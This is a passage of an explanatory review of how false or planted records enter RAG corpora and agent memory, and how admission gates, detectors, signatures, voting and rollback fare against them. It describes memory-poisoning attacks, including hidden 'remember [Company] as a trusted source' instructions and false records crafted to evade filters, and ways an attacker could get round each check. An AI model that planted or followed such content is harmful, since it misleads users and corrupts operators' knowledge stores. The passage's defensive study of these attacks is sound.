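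These results are optimistic in one respect, because all the methods in the table received the correct answer, which a real investigator may not know. Pothuru and colleagues changed only the agent's copy of the evidence, not the corpus, so later searches could still retrieve the true fact. Agents recovered from about 70% of the altered facts at the first two hops and 27% at the third. The study doesn't test false records in the corpus itself. Such a record would still be there for the next search, which would make recovery less likely but might make the record easier to identify by removing it.

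### Why the text rarely reveals intent

If a rival had planted the 400-litre figure in the help desk's email, the replay could have produced the same numbers as it did with the misread table. The replay measures how a record changes an answer, and that effect doesn't depend on why someone wrote the record.

Wording often doesn't show whether an instruction was meant to manipulate. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes companies that put hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. When a user clicks the button, the link passes an AI assistant instructions to "remember [Company] as a trusted source". A satisfied customer could type the same instruction. The evidence of intent is that the button hides the instruction from the user, and an assistant that saves only the resulting preference loses that evidence.

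False facts are even harder to judge. An email giving a colleague's new address, like the one in the GhostWriter attack, looks normal whether or not the address is real. Careful writing for retrieval doesn't prove bad intent either. MITRE defines retrieval content crafting as adversaries writing text designed to match users' questions and influence the people who ask them. Without the word "adversaries", that definition could describe much ordinary marketing.

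Some texts reveal intent, such as a web page with invisible commands addressed to AI systems. Otherwise, an investigator has to look beyond the text, for example at whether one account posted the same claim on many sites, who benefits from the claim, and whether it reappears in a new form after someone removes it. Reappearance can mislead, because an automated system may also recreate its own mistake from an old log. When the evidence is inconclusive, the investigator should leave the origin marked "unknown". The company can still trace and correct the record, but until it knows more, it should also prepare for an attacker who may try again.

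## Can a system safely store its own answers?

When a customer asks how the K4 and K6 espresso machines differ, the company's assistant may have to combine a manual, a price list and two support articles. If it stores the result, it can use that single passage to answer the next customer who asks. Some researchers therefore want systems to store more of what they generate, and to control the risk with an admission gate, a check on whether a new record may enter the store.

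How well a gate works depends mostly on whether it compares the new record with the record's source, the rest of the store, or another model's opinion.

### What there is to gain

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *WRITEBACK-RAG*, combine scattered evidence into new records. They start with training questions that come with correct answers. A model answers each question once without retrieval and once with five retrieved passages. If s₀ is the score without retrieval and s₁ the score with it, the method keeps the question only if

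s₁ − s₀ > 0.01 and s₁ > 0.1

so retrieval must have helped and the answer must be at least partly right. The model then answers again with one passage at a time, to show which passages were useful. If none helps on its own, the method takes the top two. A language model condenses the chosen passages into one short record, written like an encyclopedia entry so that it suits other questions too. It doesn't see the correct answer.

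The researchers tested four RAG methods on six collections with two small models. The new records improved results in all 48 combinations, by between 0.35 and 5.81 percentage points, with an average of 2.14. Records made with one RAG method also helped another, so the improvement seems to come from the corpus itself.

The correct answers are valuable because they come from outside the system, but the method uses them to test only the passages that go into a record. It doesn't check the finished record, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge may contain invented details. The experiment avoided the feedback loop because the method ran once and read only original documents. A company that ran it again on the enlarged corpus would lose that protection.

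Labels also take a lot of work to produce. The Natural Questions training set has 79,168 questions with answers, far more than most companies could write. Lu and colleagues suggest using a language model to judge the answers instead, but that would replace outside evidence with another model's output.

The system in *Bidirectional RAG* needs no labels and stores answers that pass its checks as it works. The table compares it with a fixed corpus and with a system that stores everything, using averages over four collections of questions.

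| System | Coverage (%) | Citation F1 (%) | Records added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed corpus | 20.33 | 58.26 | 0 |
| Checked write-back | 40.58 | 33.03 | 140 |
| Unchecked write-back | 70.50 | 16.75 | 500 |

Coverage is the share of questions for which the retriever finds a record within a set distance. The record doesn't have to be correct, so this measure favours storing everything. On three of the four collections, the fixed corpus covered none of the questions, and almost any stored answer to a similar question would have raised coverage. Citation F1, which penalises both wrong and missing citations, fell sharply even with the checks in place.

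The paper calls its write-back safe, and its formal goal includes a limit on hallucinated content in the corpus. But it doesn't report how much of the stored content was false or how many answers were correct, and it didn't test the system against an adversary. Its results show that the checks kept out most answers, but not whether they kept out the incorrect ones.

### Does the source support the record?

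The main check in *Bidirectional RAG* measures grounding, with a model trained to judge whether one text implies another. For each sentence s in an answer, it finds the retrieved document x that most strongly implies the sentence, then averages over the n sentences:

grounding = (1/n) Σ maxₓ P(x implies s)

To be stored, an answer needs an average grounding score of at least 0.65. If its three sentences score 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10, the average is 0.67 and the answer passes, even though no document supports the third sentence. Applying the threshold to each sentence would avoid this.

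An attribution check then measures how many of the answer's citations refer to documents the system retrieved. It can detect invented citations, but not citations to retrieved documents that don't support the claim.

Finally, a novelty check rejects an answer if its embedding is more than 0.90 similar to that of anything in the store. This keeps out duplicates but may also keep out corrections. "The K4 filter lasts 200 litres" and "The K4 filter lasts 400 litres" differ by one digit and probably have very similar embeddings. If the wrong sentence is already in the store, the check could reject the right one as a duplicate.

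*ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) uses a general language model for the check. After an agent extracts a fact from a conversation or document, the model rates how strongly the source supports it on a scale from 0 to 1. The model does this five times, and the fact enters memory if the average is at least 0.7. For example, ratings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 average 0.74, so the fact is stored.

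Across four models, going from one rating to ten improved precision, the share of admitted facts that are true, by less than two percentage points. Each model rereads the same text for every rating, so if it misreads the text once, it is likely to misread it again.

The researchers tested the gate on invented documents and on two sets of real conversations. In each test, they paired every true fact with a false version, so half of the candidates were false. The table gives percentages for one model, Qwen2.5-32B.

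| Test | False share of admitted facts, no gate | False share of admitted facts, with gate | True facts admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | 50 | 1.2 | 100 |
| Long conversations | 50 | 34.1 | 58 |
| Chats about personal details | 50 | 36.7 | 93 |

The first result is close to perfect, but the test used only five short source texts with unambiguous facts. Zhang and Li treat it as an upper limit on what the gate can do. The conversation tests were much harder, and also small, with 50 and 41 pairs. Judging by the percentages, the gate admitted 15 of 50 false facts in the long conversations and 22 of 41 in the chats. The other three models mostly did better, and the lowest false share on the long conversations was 18.9%.

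These false shares don't predict what would happen in a real product, where far fewer than half of the candidates may be false. If a fraction p of the candidates is false, and the gate admits a fraction a of the false ones and r of the true ones, the false share of what it admits is

ap / [ap + r(1 − p)]

For the long conversations, a is 0.30 and r is 0.58. If 5% of candidates were false, the gate would reduce the false share from 5% to 2.7%, but the agent would lose 42% of the true facts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the facts are for, since forgetting an allergy could be worse than storing several wrong restaurant preferences.

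The gate also had an unusual advantage in the conversation tests, because the researchers had first put the correct version of every test fact into the agent's memory, where the gate looked for support. It still rejected 21 of the 50 true facts in the long conversations. Zhang and Li attribute these rejections to the conversations only implying the facts, but the added records stated them outright. The retriever may have missed those records, or the model may have rated them badly.

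Even a perfect source check establishes only that a record matches its source. The rival's email to the espresso company supports the claim that the K4's filter lasts 1,000 litres, so the gate would probably rate that claim highly. Zhang and Li didn't test an adversary. Their false facts all contradicted the source, but an attacker can write a source that supports a false claim. The chunk of the manual that had lost its heading would cause the same problem by accident.

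### Do the other records agree?

A gate can instead compare a new answer with the records already in the store. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen and colleagues tested one such gate, which follows the majority. An agent starts with ten records about an invented company. At each of 150 steps, it retrieves eight records at random, answers a question from them and writes its answer back. It never deletes any records.

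When nine of the ten original records were false, the gate raised the fraction of false records in the store to 0.993 with every model. The highest possible value was 0.994 (159 of 160 records), because the one true record could not be removed.

The espresso company's store could fail in the same way. Suppose nine of its ten records about the K4's filter give the wrong figure of 400 litres. If the assistant retrieves any eight of them, at least seven will be wrong. Suppose also that the assistant still answers correctly half the time, and that the gate admits an answer only if most of the retrieved records agree with it.

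| Assistant's answer | Does the gate admit it? | False records, with gate | False records, without gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 200 litres (correct) | No | 9 of 10 | 9 of 11 |
| 400 litres | Yes | 10 of 11 | 10 of 12 |
| 200 litres (correct) | No | 10 of 11 | 10 of 13 |
| 400 litres | Yes | 11 of 12 | 11 of 14 |

With the gate, the false share rises from 90% to 92%, whereas storing all four answers would lower it to 79%. A better assistant wouldn't help, because the gate rejects every correct answer and admits every repetition of the error. The company would have to add verified records itself, and Chen and colleagues found that such records helped more when added early in a store's life.

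When only one of the ten original records was false, the gate helped or made no difference with all five models. However, it removed the chance of recovery for stores that began mostly false. Most stores that began 90% false stayed mostly false even without a gate. But in a larger set of 220 ungated runs, 39 ended with a false share below 31%, because the models had given enough correct answers despite the false majority.

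The evidence for the exact figure is also limited. The gate largely determined the outcome, so the final shares differed by only 0.0006 across the five models, and Chen and colleagues count the result as one collapse observed five times. They used only three random starting conditions per model and don't claim that more sophisticated gates would fail in the same way.

They treat ConsistencyGate as relying on the same majority principle, but a check against a source doesn't depend on the majority. The manual's table gives 200 litres for the K4 no matter how many stored records give 400, so a gate that compared new answers with the table could admit the correction and reject the error even if 99% of the store were wrong. In the conversation tests, Zhang and Li's gate did consult the agent's memory, but they had already filled it with the correct facts. A majority gate also did no harm in stores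 that started mostly true, so the two papers' results need not conflict.

The system in *Bidirectional RAG* checks new answers against the documents it retrieves, which eventually include its own earlier answers. Because the grounding score uses only the best match for each sentence, one wrong answer in the store is enough to support another. A company that wants to check answers against real sources therefore has to exclude generated records from the comparison, which requires knowing which records are generated.

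### Do other models agree?

Zhu and colleagues use several models to decide which lessons an agent should keep. In their method, Execute-Distill-Verify, two models each attempt a task twice without seeing the other's work. A third model, which hasn't attempted the task, compares the four attempts and writes lessons. The first two models then review each lesson separately, and it enters memory only if both approve. This method produced the fewest self-confirmation traps, which are lessons that endorse the agent's own mistake.

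The researchers tested how much the reviews contributed by applying different approval rules to the same set of lessons that people had labelled correct or wrong. The table gives percentages.

| Approval rule | Correct lessons kept | Wrong lessons rejected | Kept lessons that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100.0 | 0.0 | 80.0 |
| Reviewer A approves | 90.0 | 60.0 | 90.0 |
| Reviewer B approves | 88.0 | 68.0 | 91.7 |
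| Both approve | 82.0 | 88.0 | 96.5 |
| Keep the same number at random | 68.0 | 32.0 | 80.0 |

Reviewer A approved 40% of the bad lessons and reviewer B approved 32%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would approve 0.40 × 0.32 = 12.8% of them. The share that both approved was 12%. On these lessons, the second reviewer was therefore about as useful as an independent one, unlike the repeated ratings from a single model in ConsistencyGate. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many lessons were in the set, so the close match may be partly due to chance.

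Agents with these lessons also completed more tasks. In simulated customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies, the success rate was 76.4% without memory, 82.3% with lessons from four attempts by one model, and 86.6% with Execute-Distill-Verify. On tasks that weren't used to write the lessons, the rates were 76.4%, 81.1% and 85.1%.

The review accounted for only a small part of this gain. On the retail tasks, success was 87.1% without the review and 88.6% with it. When one model filled all the roles, including the reviewers', success was between 86.6% and 87.1%, no better than with different models and no review. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using different models, but it gives little reason to expect much from a model that reviews its own work.

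All the reviewers could also see evidence that no model had generated, including the task's rules and its software's responses, such as a rejected payment. But they only reread these records and didn't test the proposed lesson, so two models could misinterpret a rejection in the same way. The reviewers had also attempted the task themselves, so they might have been biased toward their own mistakes.

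Zhu and colleagues stopped adding lessons before they tested the agents, so their results don't show what happens over months of continuous write-back. Their experiments also didn't include an attacker.

### Which checks bring in new evidence?

A check brings in new evidence if its result depends on something the system didn't write. The table applies this test to the checks described above.

| Check | New evidence about the record? | An error that could still get in |
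|---|---|---|
| Comparison with correct answers from people | Yes | An invented detail that the questions don't cover |
| Results of real actions | Yes | A wrong explanation of why an action failed |
| Comparison with an original source | Yes, about what the source states | A false statement in the source |
| Review by a different model | Some | A mistake that both models make |
| Repeated ratings by the same model | Very little | A misreading that the model repeats |
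| Agreement with the system's earlier answers | None | An error that most of the records share |
| Novelty | None | Any error that isn't in the store yet |

Majority agreement can be useful evidence when the records are independent. If ten laboratories had each measured the K4's filter, a new figure that contradicted nine of them would be suspect. But an agent that writes its own records mostly produces copies, so a majority gate is least reliable in stores that agents fill themselves, where a gate is most needed.

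The best-supported way to store generated answers is therefore to write each one from original documents, compare the finished record with those documents, and test it on questions with known answers. Nobody has tested these three steps together. *WRITEBACK-RAG* comes closest, but it doesn't check the finished record.

The rival could get around each check. It can pass a source check by writing the source itself, as with the email about the K4, and avoid a check against known answers by choosing a question that nobody has labelled, such as one about a new product. A majority gate could even help the rival, because once most of the records on a subject are false, the gate would reject the company's own corrections.

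## What can be done about bad text already in the corpus?

An admission gate checks records as they arrive, so it does nothing about bad records that got past it or were already in the corpus. To deal with those, an operator can try to detect bad text, track where each record came from, change how the model reads conflicting records, or repair the store. Of the 56 defence papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed, only four mainly protect the store's integrity, track provenance or clean up afterwards, although about two-thirds of the attack papers cover attacks that begin in the store.

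### Can a detector find the bad records?

One option is to remove every page that an AI-text detector flags. The detectors that Allaham and Diakopoulos tested each missed about 30% of articles from AI-content sites. They flagged none of the 200 human texts, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. If a fraction p of pages is generated, and the detector flags a fraction s of those and f of the human pages, the share of flagged pages that are really generated is

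sp / [sp + f(1 − p)]

The table applies this to two collections of 10,000 pages, with s at 70% and f at the pessimistic 1.5%. In the first, 16% of the pages are generated, about the share the two researchers found among chatbots' citations.

| Collection | Generated pages caught | Generated pages missed | Human pages flagged | Flagged pages that are generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% generated | 1,120 | 480 | 126 | 90% |
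| 1% generated | 70 | 30 | about 149 | 32% |

In the second collection, two-thirds of the deleted pages would be human-written. The detector is equally good on both collections, but the second has far more human pages for it to misclassify.

Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would not show which text is false. In Yu and colleagues' simulation, the search-optimised pages were more accurate than the originals, so deleting them from a collection split evenly between the two would have cut the share of correct pages from 59% to 52%. Filtering out machine-written text would also delete nearly all of an agent's memory, because the agent writes most of it itself. Authorship matters more when the problem is a loss of variety. In Druck and Smith's simulation, answers stopped narrowing when no self-authored pages were added, so a filter that caught those pages could have helped.

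Watermarks make machine text easier to recognise. In a scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, software secretly divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before the model picks each word, and nudges the model towards green. Someone with the key can then count the green words. If a fraction g of the vocabulary is green and a text of T words contains G green ones, the test score is

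z = (G − gT) / √[Tg(1 − g)]

If half the vocabulary is green, an ordinary 200-word text should contain about 100 green words. A text with 130 scores 4.2, which would happen by chance about once in 90,000 texts. But the model's developer has to add the watermark, thorough rewording weakens it, and an attacker can use a model without one. A watermark also doesn't show whether the text is true.

Other filters look for signs of an attack. The filter in *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) combined a list of suspicious words, a measure of unusual text and a check for records that didn't fit the rest of the store. The test used 15 questions about an invented company's policies, with false policies planted in an agent's memory. One planted record succeeded on 14 questions without the filter and 13 with it. When the false policies were written to evade the filter, all 15 attacks succeeded.

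Sharma also presents a theorem that no filter relying only on a record's content can guarantee safety, because an attacker can always write a fluent, relevant text containing a false claim. The argument works against filters that measure relevance or fluency, but the theorem is stated too broadly, because a filter that compared each record with a verified list of policies could reject the false ones. Xu and colleagues see the same weakness across the field, where many attacks now use text that fits the corpus while many defences still rely on bad text looking odd.

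Such a filter has even fewer signs to detect when there is no attacker. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the agent wrote all the false records in good faith, apart from the starting ones, and some stores still ended up over 99% false. A language-model ranker can sometimes recognise false content, as one did in Yu and colleagues' test, but correcting a retriever's preference for machine text changes only which style ranks higher.

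### What does knowing a record's origin prove?

Provenance can be a plain label, such as "written by the assistant", or a signature that an attacker can't forge. Sharma's system signs each memory as the agent saves it, by calculating

tag = HMAC(K, content ‖ session ‖ time)

where K is a secret key, ‖ joins the pieces and HMAC is a standard function that turns them into a 256-bit code. Changing one digit of the record changes the code. Before using a record, the system recalculates the code and ignores the record if the two don't match. Someone without the key has about a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of guessing a valid code.

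Signing records stopped every attack in which someone wrote directly to the database, including the ones that evaded the content filter. It did not stop attacks in which a legitimate user got the agent to save a false policy, because the system signed that record like any other. One such record succeeded on all 15 questions, and three succeeded on 14.

A valid signature therefore shows that a holder of the key approved exactly this text and that nobody has changed it since. In Sharma's system the holder is the company's server, so the signature identifies a session, and the company needs its login records to know who was using it. If employees signed with personal keys, the signature could identify the author directly. Neither kind of signature shows that the text is true. If the espresso company's assistant signed its article about the K4, the signature would be valid even though the figure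 of 400 litres is wrong. Signing records separately also doesn't reveal whether someone has deleted one.

Another drawback is that replacing the signing key invalidates every earlier memory, and Sharma recommends replacing it every 30 to 90 days. A company could sign the old memories again, but it would first have to decide which ones it still trusted.

Source labels mark each record's origin and are meant to help the model weigh records itself. Chen and colleagues expected them to help agents recover in stores where 90% of the records were false at the start, but the labels did so for only two of the five models tested. One model's probability of repeating a false value fell from 0.799 to 0.220, but another's rose from 0.309 to 0.580.

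The researchers then tested labels that matched the truth, labels that contradicted it, and scrambled labels that carried no information. With scrambled labels, contamination averaged 0.856 on a scale from 0 to 1. The midpoint between the results for helpful and misleading labels was 0.664, so the effect of scrambled labels was closer to misleading than to neutral. This held for all five models. Uninformative labels can apparently do harm, perhaps because models treat them as informative.

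Chen and colleagues conclude that labels help only when they correlate with truth. In their stores, a record's origin was only weakly related to its truth, since most of the original records were false and the agent's answers were only as accurate as the records it read. But scrambled labels led to more contamination than partly misleading ones in every model, so the results don't support a simple rule that more accurate labels work better.

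Origin labels are still useful for counting sources. If the handbook and the coffee blog both listed the help article as their source, the assistant could count all three as one, and staff could find the copies later.

### Answering from separate groups of documents

A model that reads ten passages together can be misled by one of them. RobustRAG, which Chong Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, limits this by dividing the passages into groups, answering from each group separately and combining the answers. The guarantee is easiest to see with a simple vote. Suppose that, before an attack, n₁ groups support the leading answer and n₂ support the runner-up. If an attacker replaces at most b documents, the leading answer still wins as long as

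n₁ − n₂ > 2b

Each replaced passage can affect only its own group, so it can move at most one vote from the leading answer to the runner-up. If ten groups of one passage each all give the right answer before any replacement, the system tolerates four bad passages, but five could produce a tie.

The guarantee depends on how many retrieved passages are bad, regardless of how many mistakes or people produced them. Suppose the assistant retrieves ten passages about the K4's filter, and seven of them repeat a figure of 400 litres from the same misread table. That figure wins the vote seven to three. The formula is still correct, but it assumes that at most four passages are bad, and a single error has made that assumption false without any attacker. Giving each original source one vote would help, but only if the system could identify which passages were copies.

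ReliabilityRAG, a related method, looks for the largest set of documents that don't contradict one another. Copies can defeat that too, because seven passages with the same wrong figure don't contradict one another.

Sharma adapts the idea to agent memory by using random samples instead of fixed groups. The system retrieves m signed records, draws k of them at random, answers from those, and repeats this several times before taking a vote. If t of the m records are false, the probability that a sample contains none of them is

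p = C(m − t, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k records from m. For five samples, the claimed limit on the attacker's success is the probability that at least three contain a false record:

δ = Σ C(5, i) × (1 − p)ⁱ × p⁵⁻ⁱ, for i = 3 to 5

With one false record among 20 and five records per sample, p is 0.75 and δ is 10.4%. The table compares the limit with the measured rates, each from 450 trials with Claude Haiku 4.5.

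| Records in the pool | False records | Claimed limit (%) | Measured attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10.4 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 2 | 40.2 | Not tested |
| 20 | 3 | 68.4 | Not tested |
| 11 | 1 | 41.5 | 37.8 |
| 12 | 2 | 81.2 | 80.0 |
| 13 | 3 | 94.5 | 92.7 |

Protection disappears quickly as false records accumulate. To keep the limit at 10%, the pool needs 21 records for one false record, 39 for two and 57 for three. Few companies have 57 records on a subject as narrow as one coffee machine's filter. Sharma suggests limiting how much each user can write and rejecting near-duplicates, but honest employees and the agent itself can also create copies.

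In a more realistic test, the attacker only talked to the agent, which then wrote and signed the false record itself. Attacks succeeded in 65.3% of trials without the defence and 5.3% with it. This is the best evidence for the method, although it covers only 150 trials on the same 15 questions.

The attack's success depends heavily on how the system counts votes. When the system compared the exact wording of the answers, the attack succeeded on 14 of the 15 questions. The false answers were nearly identical, while the honest ones were variously worded versions of "I don't know", so a false answer could win with two votes out of five. When the same model first labelled each of these answers as correct, malicious or neither, the attack succeeded on only two questions.

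That labelling is the method's main weakness. The company and its policies are invented, so a judge could hardly recognise a malicious answer without being told the right one, and a real system that already knew the right answer wouldn't need a vote. A system without the right answer could group answers by meaning instead, without deciding which group was correct, but Sharma didn't test that.

The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that a malicious answer needs three of the five votes to win. With three possible labels, two malicious votes can tie with two correct ones, and the method doesn't specify how to break a tie. With seven samples, three malicious votes could beat two correct and two neutral ones. A system that declined to answer unless one label had more than half the votes would close this gap.

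Random sampling is also as likely to exclude a rare correct record as a rare false one. If only one of 20 records contains the right answer, that record has just a 10.4% chance of appearing in at least three of the five samples. Sharma reports that the full defence lowered correct answers to ordinary questions from 90% to 85%, but the number of trials implies only about 20 questions per setting, so the difference is one question. The defence also needs ten model calls per question instead of one.

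In Sharma's own comparison, attacks succeeded less often against a simpler method (3.8% of trials) than against the sampling method (8.0%). The simpler method answers once with the memory and once without it, and keeps the answer without it if the two differ. Sharma calls the results comparable because their error ranges overlap slightly, but with 450 trials each, the difference is statistically significant. The simpler method offers no guarantee, however, and it may discard true memories too. If a model has no information about the company, its answers without the memory would conflict with the company's real policies as readily as with the false ones.

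### Adding corrections or removing errors

The least disruptive repair is to add correct records without removing the bad ones. Chen and colleagues replaced 5, 15 or 45 of an agent's 150 answers with verified records, placing them at the start, evenly throughout or at the end. The table shows the percentage of stores in which more than half the records were false at the end. Without any verified records, it was 47%.

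| Verified records | At the start | Evenly spread | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 27 | 40 |
| 15 | 20 | 33 | 40 |
| 45 | 7 | 20 | 47 |

Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the conditions ranked in the same order in a follow-up with 220 runs each. Adding 45 verified records at the end worked no better than adding none, partly because each true record lowers the false share by less as the store grows. Adding one true record to a store of n records multiplies the false share by n/(n + 1), which lowers it by 9% when there are ten records and by less than 1% when there are 150. If 159 of 160 records are false, a company has to add 159 true ones to bring the false share below half, whereas deleting the false ones would leave only the true record.

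These stores retrieved records at random. Chen and colleagues also tried a retriever that ranks by similarity. In a preliminary check, it returned the same eight records at 59 steps in a row, so an agent might never read a new correction. None of the three ranking methods they tried reliably distinguished a true record from a copy with one wrong digit, because the question doesn't contain the answer. A correction should therefore replace the bad record rather than be stored alongside it.

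Operators have to find a bad record before they can replace it. In stores where 90% of the records were false, four models gave the right answer 13% to 23% of the time when asked once. When asked eight times, each time with a new random selection of records, they gave it at least once for 63% to 75% of the questions. An operator could use disagreement between repeated answers to decide which records to investigate, though it doesn't show which answer is right, and nobody has tested it as a way to detect false records.

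While staff investigate a suspect record, they can quarantine it by hiding it from the retriever but keeping it as evidence. If they confirm the error, they should also find the record's descendants, meaning every record based on it directly or indirectly. This is easy if each record lists its sources. But deleting all the descendants may destroy useful text. The espresso company's staff handbook has one wrong figure and perhaps hundreds of right ones, so staff should correct that figure rather than delete the handbook. The company doesn't control the coffee blog, but it can block the blog from its assistant's searches.

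Rollback restores an earlier copy of the whole store. Suppose the company published the bad article in March and noticed in June. Restoring February's copy removes the article and anything later derived from it, but it also removes three months of good articles. Keeping generated records in a separate index, as some write-back systems do, reduces the loss because rolling back that index leaves the original documents unchanged.

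Rebuilding starts from the original documents and generates everything else again. In EAL-BENCH, regular rebuilding prevented false permissions better than the other safeguards tested. It can't correct a false statement in an original document, though, and it can repeat a processing mistake. If the software still separates the K4's filter table from its heading, a rebuilt knowledge base may contain the same error. An agent's action log can also bring back a deleted rule, so staff have to decide which parts of the log count as original evidence.

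Some proposals would remove old records automatically. Lam and colleagues suggest giving each memory a freshness score,

w = exp[−(d/η)^κ]

where d is the time since the agent last successfully retrieved the memory, η sets how quickly the score falls and κ sets the shape of the curve. The system archives or deletes a memory when its score gets too low. With η at 30 days and κ at 1, a memory that nobody has used for 60 days scores 0.14. This suits outdated preferences, but it could protect a popular error. The assistant may retrieve the wrong help article every day, which keeps its score near 1, while the score of a correct record that it seldom uses falls towards zero.

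Recovery is the least tested of the four defences. Lam and colleagues' framework is conceptual, and Sharma mentions rollback from signed logs but does not test it. Chen and colleagues argue that forgetting should remain useful as a store grows, but their stores never delete anything. Other experiments removed a single bad lesson or rebuilt a memory from a complete history. A fuller test would plant an error, let it spread through summaries and copies, remove the original and everything derived from it, and then measure how often the error returned and how much good information the repair destroyed.

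### Matching the defence to the failure

| Defence | Failures it can address | Failures it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI-text detector or watermark | Answers that depend on recycled machine-written pages | False human text, edited or unmarked machine text, errors in an agent's own memory |
| Filter for suspicious content | Obvious commands and clumsy planted text | Fluent false claims, honest mistakes |
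| Source labels | Copies that pass as separate sources | Errors in trusted sources, copies with no recorded origin |
| Signed records | Direct tampering with the store | False records that arrive through the normal route |
| Separate answers and a vote | A few false records among many independent ones | Many copies of one error, facts that appear in only one record |
| Adding verified records | Errors in a young or small store | Errors in a large store, or a retriever that keeps returning the old records |
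| Deleting a record and correcting its descendants | A known error with a recorded history | Untraced copies, pages on other people's sites |
| Rollback | Recent contamination with a known start date | Errors older than the saved copy |
| Rebuilding from originals | Mistakes in summaries and generated articles | False originals, processing faults that nobody has fixed |
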